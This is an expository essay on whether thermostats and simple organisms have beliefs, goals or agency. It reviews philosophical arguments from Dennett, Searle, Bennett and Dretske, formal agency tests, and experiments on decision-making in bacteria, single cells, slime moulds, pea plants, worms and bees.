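Dennett is willing to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the boiler is on and that turning it on will make the room warmer. But the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so Dennett replaces the words with letters. The thermostat believes that A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F, it should do K. With a different sensor and a different output, the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

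Suppose we give the thermostat more links with the world: an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. We also let it choose its fuel, find the cheapest reliable supplier and check for draughts. It would then be very difficult to use this device to control a train. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its internal states would suit, and so narrows what those states can mean. Eventually, the only practical interpretation is that it has beliefs about heat and this room.

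Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous. Even our beliefs depend partly on where we are. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet that looks exactly like Earth. If someone instantly swapped you with your double there, you wouldn't notice, so your beliefs are about the boiler in your own cellar only because you are actually connected to it. A thermostat's beliefs are about a particular boiler for the same reason. But almost any change in our surroundings would change what we believe, whereas someone could move the thermostat's mechanism from a room to a water tank and it would register no difference.

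Dennett holds that the thermostat has beliefs, but that they have hardly any content. We interpret its state as the belief that the room is too cold, but little about the thermostat itself makes that the right interpretation.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy answered that it had three. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle admires the courage of that answer but calls McCarthy's view the best example of the exaggerated claims people make for computers.

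Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues that a theory of mind has to explain why people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that ascribes beliefs to both is false. He adds that real beliefs can be strong or weak, dogmatic or hesitant, and that a piece of metal on a wall could not have such beliefs.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that nobody is claiming that all machinery has beliefs. Telephones, light switches and calculators don't. He thought we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it, which is sometimes true of thermostats. For example, we might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. The child already knows what it means to fool someone, so can understand what will happen.

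McCarthy also compares the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. If we only had to deal with empty collections and single objects, we wouldn't need numbers. But a theory of numbers that left out 0 and 1 would be worse, and a theory of belief should likewise include the simplest cases.

This answers the charge that McCarthy finds minds everywhere, but it doesn't establish that the thermostat's beliefs are real. A false description can still support a correct prediction, as when a child who hears that the sun goes to bed predicts that it will get dark. Searle's remark about strong and weak beliefs is a better reason to exclude the thermostat, because its supposed beliefs don't vary in strength. However, the remark wouldn't exclude the heating controller that estimates the temperature and tracks how uncertain the estimate is.

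Searle's best-known argument doesn't settle the matter either. In it, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the symbols. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a reader could accept this conclusion about language and still think a robot could have the beliefs and desires of a dog.

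### The unity condition

Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes a test that the thermostat fails. Bennett agrees that the thermostat illustrates how beliefs and desires explain action, since it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. The philosopher Ned Block described a vending machine that charges a dime for a Coke, or a nickel if someone has already put in a nickel, and compared its state after the first nickel to wanting another. Bennett objects that this machine doesn't even illustrate how beliefs and desires explain action, since it never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel.

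But a single mechanical rule covers everything that these apparent beliefs and desires explain about a thermostat. For example, if the set point is 68°F, the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70. Bennett holds that when one mechanical account covers exactly the same behaviour as the account in terms of beliefs, we should keep the mechanical one and reject the other as false.

The general principle, called the unity condition, is that a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its behaviour falls under a single generalisation about what it wants and thinks, but under no single mechanical generalisation. An animal looking for food might run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to various sights, smells and sounds. Biologists could in principle explain each episode chemically, but the chemistry would not show what the episodes have in common, that the animal had evidence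 that what it did would get it food. This common feature also allows new predictions, such as that the animal will go after a certain rabbit in one way or another.

Turning a thermostat's dial doesn't give it the variety it needs to count as having beliefs and desires. Bennett treats inputs that differ only in the settings of a few parameters as one kind, so a thermostat follows the same rule at 16 degrees as at 20. Very different mechanisms can fit McCarthy's three beliefs, but that doesn't provide the variety either, because each thermostat contains only one mechanism.

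Bennett's example from nature is a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. It seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. Suppose we discovered that a single mechanism was responsible, in which a nearby fly triggers the tongue and the fly's position determines the tongue's direction. Bennett thinks most thoughtful people would stop explaining the behavior in terms of wanting and thinking. The philosopher Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its beliefs when we made a discovery about it. Bennett replies that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether we know about it.

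The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition would deny beliefs to any creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that this description covers two kinds of creature. One makes a single kind of movement in response to a single kind of stimulus, and Bennett sees no strong reason to say that it has beliefs. The other makes the same movement in response to many different signs of a fly. It meets the condition because no single kind of stimulus is present every time it acts.

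Adams and Dickinson's rats are perhaps a harder case. A rat that sees one lever and presses it in one way looks like Peacocke's first creature, yet the rats pressed less once illness had made the food from the lever unpleasant to them. Bennett could include the illness among the inputs, and then no single kind of stimulus would explain when a rat presses. But the list of inputs would then be very long, since almost anything a rat has learned might affect what it does. Bennett acknowledges that a full account of how past experience changes later behaviour would need more than a list of links between stimuli and movements.

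Dennett's enriched thermostat would easily meet the condition, because no simple rule about stimuli and movements covers everything it does. It responds to shivering, speech and the date by turning on the boiler, buying fuel or checking for draughts. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, says the condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artefacts. Bennett also treats it as a matter of degree and thinks adopting it would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". Both philosophers accept degrees, so they disagree mainly about whether an ordinary thermostat is at the bottom of the scale or below it.

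Meeting the unity condition isn't enough for beliefs and desires to explain anything. Bennett imagines that Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and that they all happen to have the same system of local government. We can't explain Joe's hatred of Detroit by its system of government, or predict that he will hate the next city that has it. Similarly, it might be a coincidence that an animal has many mechanisms that get it food. To explain its behaviour by saying that it wants food, we need some reason why it has these mechanisms, such as evolution, a designer or the animal's own learning.

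### Triggering and structuring causes

The origin of a mechanism also matters for Bradley's claim that the reason we give for a thermostat's action is not its cause. Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets off a behaviour, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger leads to that behaviour rather than another.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bends a metal strip and closes a circuit. This doesn't explain why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke.

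In Bradley's example, the cold triggered the switch to close. Someone's knowledge that heating warms rooms is a structuring cause, because it led them to connect the switch to a heater. Bradley's claim still holds, because that knowledge belongs to the person and not to the thermostat.

Dretske wanted to know whether what an internal state indicates can itself cause behaviour. An engineer connects a thermostat's strip to a heater because the strip indicates the temperature, but the engineer's beliefs explain why it is connected. An engineer who wrongly thought that a strip indicated temperature would have connected it in the same way.

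A rat can learn to press a bar when a light is on, without an engineer wiring it to do so. On Dretske's account, an internal state of the rat comes to control the movement because it indicates the light, and so becomes a simple belief.

Lockery and Stich compare this account with what biologists know about *Aplysia*, a sea slug that withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. A shock to the tail strengthens this response. If experimenters repeatedly pair the shock with activity in one sensory neuron from the siphon, that neuron's effect on the gill becomes stronger, but the effect of an unpaired neuron doesn't. The slug doesn't have to do anything to cause the shock, so this isn't the same kind of learning as the rat's. But in both animals, which connection becomes stronger depends on what the neuron or state indicates. The slug's connections exist before training,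 unlike the engineer's wires, but Lockery and Stich don't think this matters to Dretske's account.

We could also build a thermostat that is more like the rat. It would have sensors for temperature, light and humidity, try connecting each of them to the heater, and keep whichever connection held the room closest to 20 degrees. It would end up using the temperature sensor because of what that sensor indicates, not because an engineer chose it. An engineer would still have decided that 20 degrees counts as success.

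### Objections to Dretske

Lockery and Stich conclude that the kind of state Dretske describes in the rat is useful for explaining animal behaviour but is a poor model of human belief. Suppose pressing the bar brings food only some of the times the light flashes. The claim that the rat's state represents only the flashes that lead to food doesn't fit its behaviour, because the rat can't tell these flashes from the others and presses the bar at both. If the state instead represents anything that sets it off, it can never be wrong, whereas human beliefs can be. Human beliefs can also be much more specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but didn't believe that his mother would be, though they were the same person.

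Another objection is that the meaning of the rat's state can't have structured its behaviour. On Dretske's account, the state acquires the function of indicating the light through training, so this function can't explain why the training worked. The fact that the state indicated the light all along can't explain it either, because indication is a reliable connection, and the training depended only on what happened on particular occasions. If the state, the light and the food had occurred together fifty times by pure luck, the rat's brain would have changed in the same way. On this view, the structuring causes are the particular occasions on which the three occurred together.

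Dretske could reply that indication is still part of the explanation, because the reliable connection between the state and the light is why they occurred together so often. This seems right, but it makes indication an indirect cause. It also implies that the meaning the state has after training explains nothing about how the rat came to press the bar.

A third criticism is that reasons aren't causes. In a passage quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske compares two cases, a thermostat that turns on a furnace because the temperature has dropped and a duke who stands up because the queen has entered. The article argues that "because" has a different meaning in each case. In Dutch, the conjunction *doordat* suits only the thermostat, and *aangezien* suits only the duke, who can consider what to do. This is good evidence that people distinguish the two cases, but reasons could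 still be a special kind of cause. As the article notes, Dutch also has a third conjunction, *omdat*, which suits both.

Even if Dretske's account survives these objections, it doesn't supply the judgement that Bradley requires and a thermostat lacks. A rat that presses a bar out of habit does so because pressing paid off in the past, so its behaviour has the kind of structuring cause Dretske requires. But the rat makes no judgement about what pressing will bring now.

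### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a device by giving a rule that determines its output from its inputs, or as an agent by giving a goal that it tries to achieve. They then ask which description makes its actual behaviour more probable. If M_agent and M_device are the probabilities of the behaviour under all the descriptions of each kind, weighted by how plausible each description was to begin with, and the two kinds start out equally likely, then

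P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. An agent heads for a balloon by a shortest path, apart from occasional mistakes. The results for four paths were as follows:

| Path | Better description | How many times more probable |
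|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

Orseau and colleagues calculated whether a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another came from a device or an agent. It looked like the work of a device when they considered only agents with fixed goals, but strongly like the work of an agent when they included agents that could change their goals. So the calculation can give a definite answer that still depends heavily on which agents the observer has thought of.

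Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command" are about equally simple. One way to weigh descriptions is to halve a description's initial weight for every extra bit of length. If both descriptions of the thermostat predict the same behaviour, watching it for longer won't change their relative weights. The probability that it is an agent is then one half if the descriptions are the same length, and 8/9 if the description in terms of a goal is 3 bits shorter.

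We could test which description is better by connecting the thermostat to an air conditioner. In a cold room, a device following its rule would close the switch, while an agent pursuing its goal would leave it open. Suppose each description allows a one in ten chance of a mistake. Each time the thermostat closes the switch in a cold room, the odds that it is a device are multiplied by 9, so even odds become 729 to 1 after three such occasions. An observer could still describe it as an agent that believes it is connected to a heater and never learns otherwise, but that description is longer and so less probable from the start.

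A system doesn't have to look ahead to count as an agent by this test. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose good moves without searching through the moves that might follow. Describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while describing it as trying to win takes a few words. The case for calling it an agent is therefore much stronger than the case for the thermostat, although neither compares the consequences of its actions in the way Bradley requires.

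### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the question has no answer until we choose a frame of reference. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that facts about the system don't determine.

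We could draw the thermostat's boundary around the strip and switch alone, or include the heater. If we count the person who set the dial among the causes, we may decide that the thermostat's actions really come from that person. The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule must change, because it always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Virgo and colleagues' observer had to make some of the same choices.

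The goal condition is the most difficult to apply. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that sets the temperature to 20 degrees whatever happens. We can still say its goal is to set the temperature to 20. We could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that the description be useful, and choosing that principle is part of choosing a frame.

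*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. But a property can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because we know how to convert one speed into the other, while Abel and colleagues haven't yet defined their frames precisely and so have no rule for converting one verdict about a thermostat into another.

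Kagan and colleagues look instead for a condition that depends only on how a system processes information. They define three classes of system. Systems in the first class have no memory and react only to their present input. Those in the second have internal states, so past inputs can also affect what they do, but their rules stay the same. In the third class, a system's own activity changes its rules. Kagan and colleagues think only systems in the third class can be agents.

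Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on-off thermostats in the first class, though a thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 degrees seems to fit their definition of the second, because the position of its switch depends on past readings. It isn't an agent in either class. A thermostat that learned from previous mornings how early to start heating the house would be in the third class, but they say that being in this class is necessary for agency, without saying that it is enough.

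## Decisions in bacteria, slime moulds, plants, worms and insects

Organisms with small brains, or none, also have to choose where to go, what to eat and where to grow. Natural selection can give an organism a fixed response, much as an engineer builds one into a thermostat, so sensible behaviour alone doesn't show which of Bradley's capacities the organism has. To show that, experimenters have to rule out simpler mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour.

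### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in runs that last about a second. Between runs it tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. It can't steer towards food, but it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so runs that happen to lead towards the source last longer. Biologists usually call this chemotaxis, although *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes "chemokinesis" as more accurate for a cell that changes only its speed or how often it turns.

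To register whether the concentration is rising, the cell has to compare the present with the recent past. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme called CheA, and the more active CheA is, the more often the cell tumbles. A simplified model of the comparison has two equations:

a = a₀ − G(ln c − M)

dM/dt = (a₀ − a)/(Gτ).

Here a is the activity of CheA, a₀ is its resting level, c is the concentration, and G is the cell's sensitivity. M is a chemical memory, which the cell stores by adding methyl groups to its receptors or removing them. In the first equation, the activity drops when the concentration is higher than the memory records. In the second, the memory keeps changing until the activity returns to its resting level.

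This is integral feedback, like the heater that keeps a running total of past shortfalls. Combining the two equations gives dM/dt = (ln c − M)/τ, so M is also a running average of the logarithm of the recent concentration. Once the concentration stops changing, the activity returns to a₀ however high the concentration is, and the cell can detect the next change.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured this response in 442 cells held in place. When they raised or lowered the concentration by 10%, the cells adapted with a time constant of about 10 seconds. At the sensitivity they measured, a 10% rise initially lowers the activity by about 0.16, and ten seconds later the activity is still about 0.06 below its starting level.

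A swimming cell gets much weaker signals. In a gradient where the concentration rises by 0.2% every hundredth of a millimetre, a one-second run at a typical speed changes the concentration around the cell by about 0.25%. This should change the activity by roughly 0.004, while random fluctuations in the activity are about twenty times as large.

A cell would need about 1 bit of information per second to tell before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Based on measurements by Mattingly and colleagues, a cell in this gradient gets about 0.009 bits per second, so collecting one bit would take nearly two minutes. The cell still climbs the gradient at almost a thousandth of a millimetre per second, because a very slight bias adds up over many runs.

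They also derived the highest speed that any cell swimming this way could reach at a given information rate. The limit is proportional to the square root of that rate, so a cell with a quarter of the information could still climb half as fast. Real cells reached about 66% of the limit, which means they use most of the little information they have.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found, in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, that *E. coli* cells encode about a hundred times less information than the molecules arriving at their receptors make available. Most of the loss comes from noise in the cell's own signalling. Researchers had previously suspected that the random arrival of molecules limited how much information the cells could encode.

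The activity of CheA is a reasonable candidate for a representation, since its function is to indicate whether conditions are improving, and it can be wrong. In these experiments, for example, it responds to an attractant that resembles the amino acid aspartate but that *E. coli* can't feed on. The same activity sets the tumbling rate, so the cell has no belief separate from its response, and the evaluation of rising attractant levels as good is built into the chemistry. Nothing in the mechanism predicts what a tumble will lead to. The bacterium is therefore rather like a thermostat that responds to changes in its readings instead of their level.

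### A single cell with several responses

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to algae and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny hairs called cilia. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that when it is repeatedly irritated, it first bends away, then changes the beating of its cilia, then contracts, and finally detaches and swims off. Two researchers failed to reproduce this in 1967, which discredited the work, although they had used another species of *Stentor* that tends to swim freely.

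Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated Jennings's experiment with the right species. His irritant, a red powder, rarely had any effect, so they squirted the cells with plastic beads in a solution containing the poison sodium azide. Few cells went through the whole series. But all 44 cells that detached had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or changed the beating of their cilia.

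Of the 44 cells that both contracted and showed one of the two milder responses, 40 showed the milder response first. If the order were random, the expected number would be 22, with a standard deviation of √44/2, or about 3.3, so 40 is more than five standard deviations above that.

Dexter and colleagues then counted how many cells were still attached after each contraction. The proportion remaining after *k* contractions was close to

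(1 − *p*)ᵏ, with *p* = 0.50.

Of 40 cells, about 20 would still be attached after one contraction, 10 after two and 5 after three, as we would expect if each cell had a 50% chance of detaching after every contraction. However, the experimenters saw most cells detach only once, so the same pattern could arise if each cell detached after its own fixed number of contractions and that number varied between cells in the right way.

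Perhaps the simplest explanation of the order is that an irritant builds up and each response has a different threshold, lowest for bending and highest for detaching. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that the cells may have been reacting to accumulated azide. They also didn't set a fixed period for watching each cell undisturbed. In 70 observations made before stimulation, they saw one of the four behaviours 10 times, nearly always a milder one.

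The experiment shows that *Stentor* has several responses to similar stimulation and that its past affects which one it gives. Bending away before detaching makes sense, because bending may be enough and detaching means giving up a feeding place, but this order is not evidence that the cell compares what each response would achieve. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour are still mostly unclear.

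### Slime moulds and added options

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that creeps across the forest floor as a network of tubes. Its parts pulse, and a part that touches food pulses faster and draws more of the cell's contents towards it.

In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave slime moulds a choice between patches with different amounts of food and light. Slime moulds avoid light, so the two features could conflict. The moulds' preferences were transitive, so they could in principle come from a single ranking of the patches.

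When Latty and Beekman gave slime moulds a third option that was worse than the other two, the moulds chose one of the original options more often. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this effect in starved moulds and concludes that they compare foods with one another instead of giving each an intrinsic value. An agent with a fixed utility for each food would not change its preference between two foods because a worse one was added.

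However, the shift doesn't require the cell to compare anything. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, it can happen because whichever option is ahead attracts still more of the cell. If this feedback is too weak, the cell stays spread out, and if it is too strong, a chance event early on can decide the outcome. The best strength depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change how often the cell ends up at the best one.

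The shift does not have to be a mistake, either. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal that gets as much food as possible can violate transitivity and change its preference when an option is added, because the foods available now can indicate which ones will be available soon. For example, if a poor food often appears shortly before a better one, the animal has a reason to wait when it sees the poor food, even if it would never eat it.

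### The slime mould and the two-armed bandit

In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with two machines has to try both to learn which pays better, but each coin put in the worse machine would, on average, have earned more in the other.

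Each mould started between two strips of jelly, each 31 millimetres long. Some of the millimetre-wide sites on a strip contained oats, and the rest were blank. In one version, one strip had four food sites and the other had eight. When the strips were equally good, the moulds explored both about equally. When one was better, they typically explored about seven sites on each and then moved rapidly along the better one. If the food was in random places, they explored about eleven.

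The moulds also did well when both arms had eight food sites but one arm had twice as much oat in total, so they weren't responding only to the number of sites.

Reid and colleagues then compared ten rules that might explain the moulds' movements. The best fit was a rule they call "Relative Successes":

P(move right) = A_R / (A_L + A_R),

where A_R and A_L are the numbers of food sites found on the right and left, plus one each. After finding three food sites on the right and one on the left, the mould would move right with probability 4/6. Since the arms differed from the start, the mould might simply have moved towards nearby food that it could already detect, but a rule based on this fitted poorly.

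The successful rule is flawed because it ignores how many sites a mould explored to find the food. Suppose a mould has found four food sites among 20 on the right and three among five on the left. The left arm seems three times as rich, but the rule gives the mould a 5/9 probability of moving right. Reid and colleagues tested several rules that would avoid this mistake by estimating the proportion of food sites, but these fitted the moulds' behaviour less well.

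It is also unclear how much the mould has to remember. A mould that has crept along an arm may still be touching the food it found there, in which case its "past successes" are partly food it is sensing now. Reid and colleagues note that the rule needs no central calculation, since each part of the cell can strengthen the flow towards nearby food. They tested each mould only once, so they attribute the rule to evolution, not to learning from earlier tests.

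*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, defines a decision as selecting an option based on characteristics of the alternatives that the organism can perceive. Slime moulds make decisions by this definition, but the review also says that simple movements towards or away from a stimulus can explain most of their choices between two foods, temperatures or light levels. The bandit results are harder to explain this way, but they don't show that a mould predicts what it would find by continuing along either arm.

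### Neither machines nor thinkers

These experiments have encouraged some biologists to speak of cognition in single cells. Lyon (2015) describes the idea that microbes "know their world, not merely bump into it" as controversial but old, since Jennings had already argued that we could learn about our own behaviour from theirs. Others reply that bacteria are just chemical machines.

Fulda (2017) argues in *Natural Agency* that both sides wrongly assume that only something with cognition can be an agent, an assumption he traces to Descartes. If that were true, bacteria would have to be either automata or thinkers. Fulda finds both options implausible, because bacteria behave too adaptively to be automata and can't respond to an open-ended range of reasons the way thinkers can.

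Fulda instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances. An affordance is something an environment offers a particular organism, given what that organism needs and can do. For example, a sugar gradient offers *E. coli* a way to find food, but offers nothing to a plant rooted nearby. This kind of agency comes in degrees and doesn't require beliefs or reasoning.

In a later paper, *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda identifies two marks of a system with a goal. It is persistent, meaning it keeps heading for the goal despite disturbances, and plastic, meaning it changes what it does when circumstances require. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had, and an amoeba hunting another cell adjusts in much the same way. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, Fulda distinguishes an organism's own goals from a thermostat's, which come from its designer.

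*Stentor* fits this account better than *E. coli*, because it has several ways of escaping an irritant, while the bacterium only changes how often it tumbles. *E. coli* also keeps swimming towards a chemical that it can't eat, so it doesn't do whatever feeding requires. Fulda can accept this, since agency comes in degrees and every organism has limits. But if the bacterium's behaviour follows one simple rule, it differs from a thermostat mainly in where its goal comes from.

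One can therefore accept Fulda's middle position and still doubt that bacteria have Bradley's capacities. An organism can have goals of its own and act in ways that usually achieve them without judging what its actions will bring about.

### Peas in variable soil

Plants can't move to better soil, but they can choose where to grow their roots. For *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots. The average nutrient concentration was the same in both pots, but the concentration was constant in one and varied in the other.

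Risk sensitivity theory predicts that the better pot depends on how much the plant needs. Suppose a constant pot would supply 4 units over a season, and a variable pot would supply either 0 or 8 with equal probability. A plant that needs 5 units to produce seeds should choose the variable pot, because the constant one would never supply enough. A plant that needs only 3 should choose the constant pot.

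The peas behaved roughly as the theory predicts. According to the University of Oxford, they grew more roots in the variable pot when the average concentration was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

A plant could do this without registering variability. Suppose roots grow in proportion to the square of the concentration when nutrients are scarce. A constant level of 2 gives a growth of 4, while a level that alternates between 0 and 4 gives an average growth of 8. When nutrients are plentiful, each further increase may add less growth. If growth then follows the square root of the concentration, a constant level of 20 gives about 4.5, while a level that alternates between 4 and 36 gives an average of 4. So roots that respond only to the current concentration could favour variable pots in poor soil and constant pots in rich soil.

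Dener and colleagues acknowledge that such responses may explain some of their results. The experiment is good evidence that peas respond to nutrient levels in a way that suits their circumstances, but weak evidence that they evaluate risk.

### Can peas learn what a breeze means?

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) made a stronger claim in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They grew pea seedlings in the dark at the bottom of Y-shaped tubes, with a fan and a blue light at the top of one or both arms. For three days, they switched on the fan an hour before the light. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for some plants and always in opposite arms for others.

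On the fourth day, the experimenters left the lights off as the plants reached the fork. The plants without a fan all grew towards the arm where the light had last been. For the rest, the experimenters placed the fan where, based on the training, it would indicate light in the other arm. About two thirds of these plants grew in the direction the fan indicated. If this result is right, the plants had learned to expect light from a cue that had originally meant nothing to them.

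Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and had someone who didn't know how each had been trained record where it grew. The differences between plants with and without a fan were no longer significant:

| Position of fan and light in training | 2016: plants and p value | 2020: plants and p value |
|---|---|---|
| Same arm | 23, p = 0.0027 | 121, p = 0.335 |
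| Opposite arms | 22, p = 0.0017 | 82, p = 0.387 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fan has no effect.

Markel's plants had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, even without a fan. This makes the failure harder to interpret, because a learned response to the fan would have been hard to detect among plants that were already growing in both directions. Markel also used a different variety of pea and had to exclude about 40% of the plants for growing too fast or too slowly. The original team replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020) that Markel's procedure was "unsuitable for testing for associative learning".

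A simpler explanation of the original result is that air from the fan disrupted the plants' growth towards the last light. They would then have grown at random, and would still have differed sharply from plants that all grew the same way. With only 13 plants in some groups, a two-thirds majority is hard to distinguish from an even split. Markel included extra controls to look for this effect and found none, but plants with no fan were already growing almost at random, so a fan had little to disrupt.

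In 2026, *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* argued that disputes about plant intelligence are mostly about how to interpret the evidence. The dispute over associative learning is an exception, because it is about the evidence itself. *Debunking a myth* reports that the positive results of earlier studies, most of them from the 1960s, have not been replicated either. For now, there is no good reason to think that peas have learned expectations.

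### Consistent choices in a worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, tested whether its choices are consistent enough to come from maximising a utility. They held each worm in a tiny channel where it could move its head between two streams of different bacteria, and recorded how much it ate from each stream.

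Changing the density of a stream is like changing a price, because a worm needs more time to eat the same amount from a thinner stream. Suppose a worm has ten minutes to eat and makes these choices:

| | Minutes per unit of food A | Minutes per unit of food B | What the worm eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 1 | 2 | 2 units of A, 4 of B |
| Second test | 2 | 1 | 4 units of A, 2 of B |

In the first test, the worm could have eaten the second test's meal in eight minutes, so it seems to prefer the first meal. In the second test, it could have eaten the first meal in eight minutes, so it seems to prefer the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of each food can explain both choices. Economists have proved that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, even across longer chains of choices, some utility function always fits it.

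The worms' choices passed this test. Their preferences also depended on which bacteria they had eaten before, and learning these preferences required the signalling chemical dopamine. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the worms behave as if they represent the value of the foods and try to maximise it.

A worm could also pass the test by following a very simple rule. If it always spent 60% of its time in stream A and 40% in stream B, the amounts it ate from each would maximise A^0.6 × B^0.4, however dense the streams were. It wouldn't have to represent or compare the values of the two foods. Experience might change how it divides its time. Consistent choices therefore fit Savage's sense of "as if", but we can't infer from them what happens inside the worm.

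The worm's choices aren't always consistent either. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain doses, worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group's preferences can be circular even if each member's are transitive, but the researchers found that differences between individual worms didn't explain this case.

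They traced the circular preferences to the way one odour affects a single sensory neuron's response to another. Suppose isoamyl alcohol attracts worms with a strength of 5, diacetyl with 4 and trimethylthiazole with 3. If trimethylthiazole also reduces the response to isoamyl alcohol from 5 to 2, the worm will prefer isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, diacetyl to trimethylthiazole, and trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol. The inconsistency arises before the signals reach anything that could compare values.

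*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (Millet, Faumont and colleagues, 2025) reports that worms' food choices resemble effort discounting, in which a reward is worth less to an animal the more effort it requires. This suggests that food quality isn't the only thing that affects the worms' choices. But a worm that gives up sooner on food that is hard to eat could make similar choices without comparing food and effort on a common scale.

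### Bees that decline to choose

In 2013, Clint Perry and Andrew Barron tested whether honey bees respond to their own uncertainty. A free-flying bee had to choose between two visual targets. A correct choice brought sugar and a wrong one brought bitter quinine, but the bee could also leave without choosing. Bees left more often when the targets were hard to tell apart, and a higher proportion of their choices was correct when they could leave. They also left without choosing in a new task.

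The bees may have been judging how likely they were to be right, but Perry and Barron point out that ordinary learning might also explain the results. Suppose sugar is worth 1, quinine is worth −1, and leaving is worth 0.3 because the next trial may be easier. If a bee is right 60% of the time with a difficult pair, choosing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should leave. If it is right 90% of the time with an easy pair, choosing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it should stay and choose. A bee could learn these values from the results of earlier choices without estimating its chances of being right.

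The new task counts against this explanation, because the bees had no stored values for the new targets. But a bee might use its own hesitation as a cue. In *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, bees that made their first choice sooner were more accurate. A bee that left whenever it hadn't chosen within a few seconds would therefore avoid many mistakes. This would be a crude response to uncertainty, though perhaps not much cruder than some that people use.

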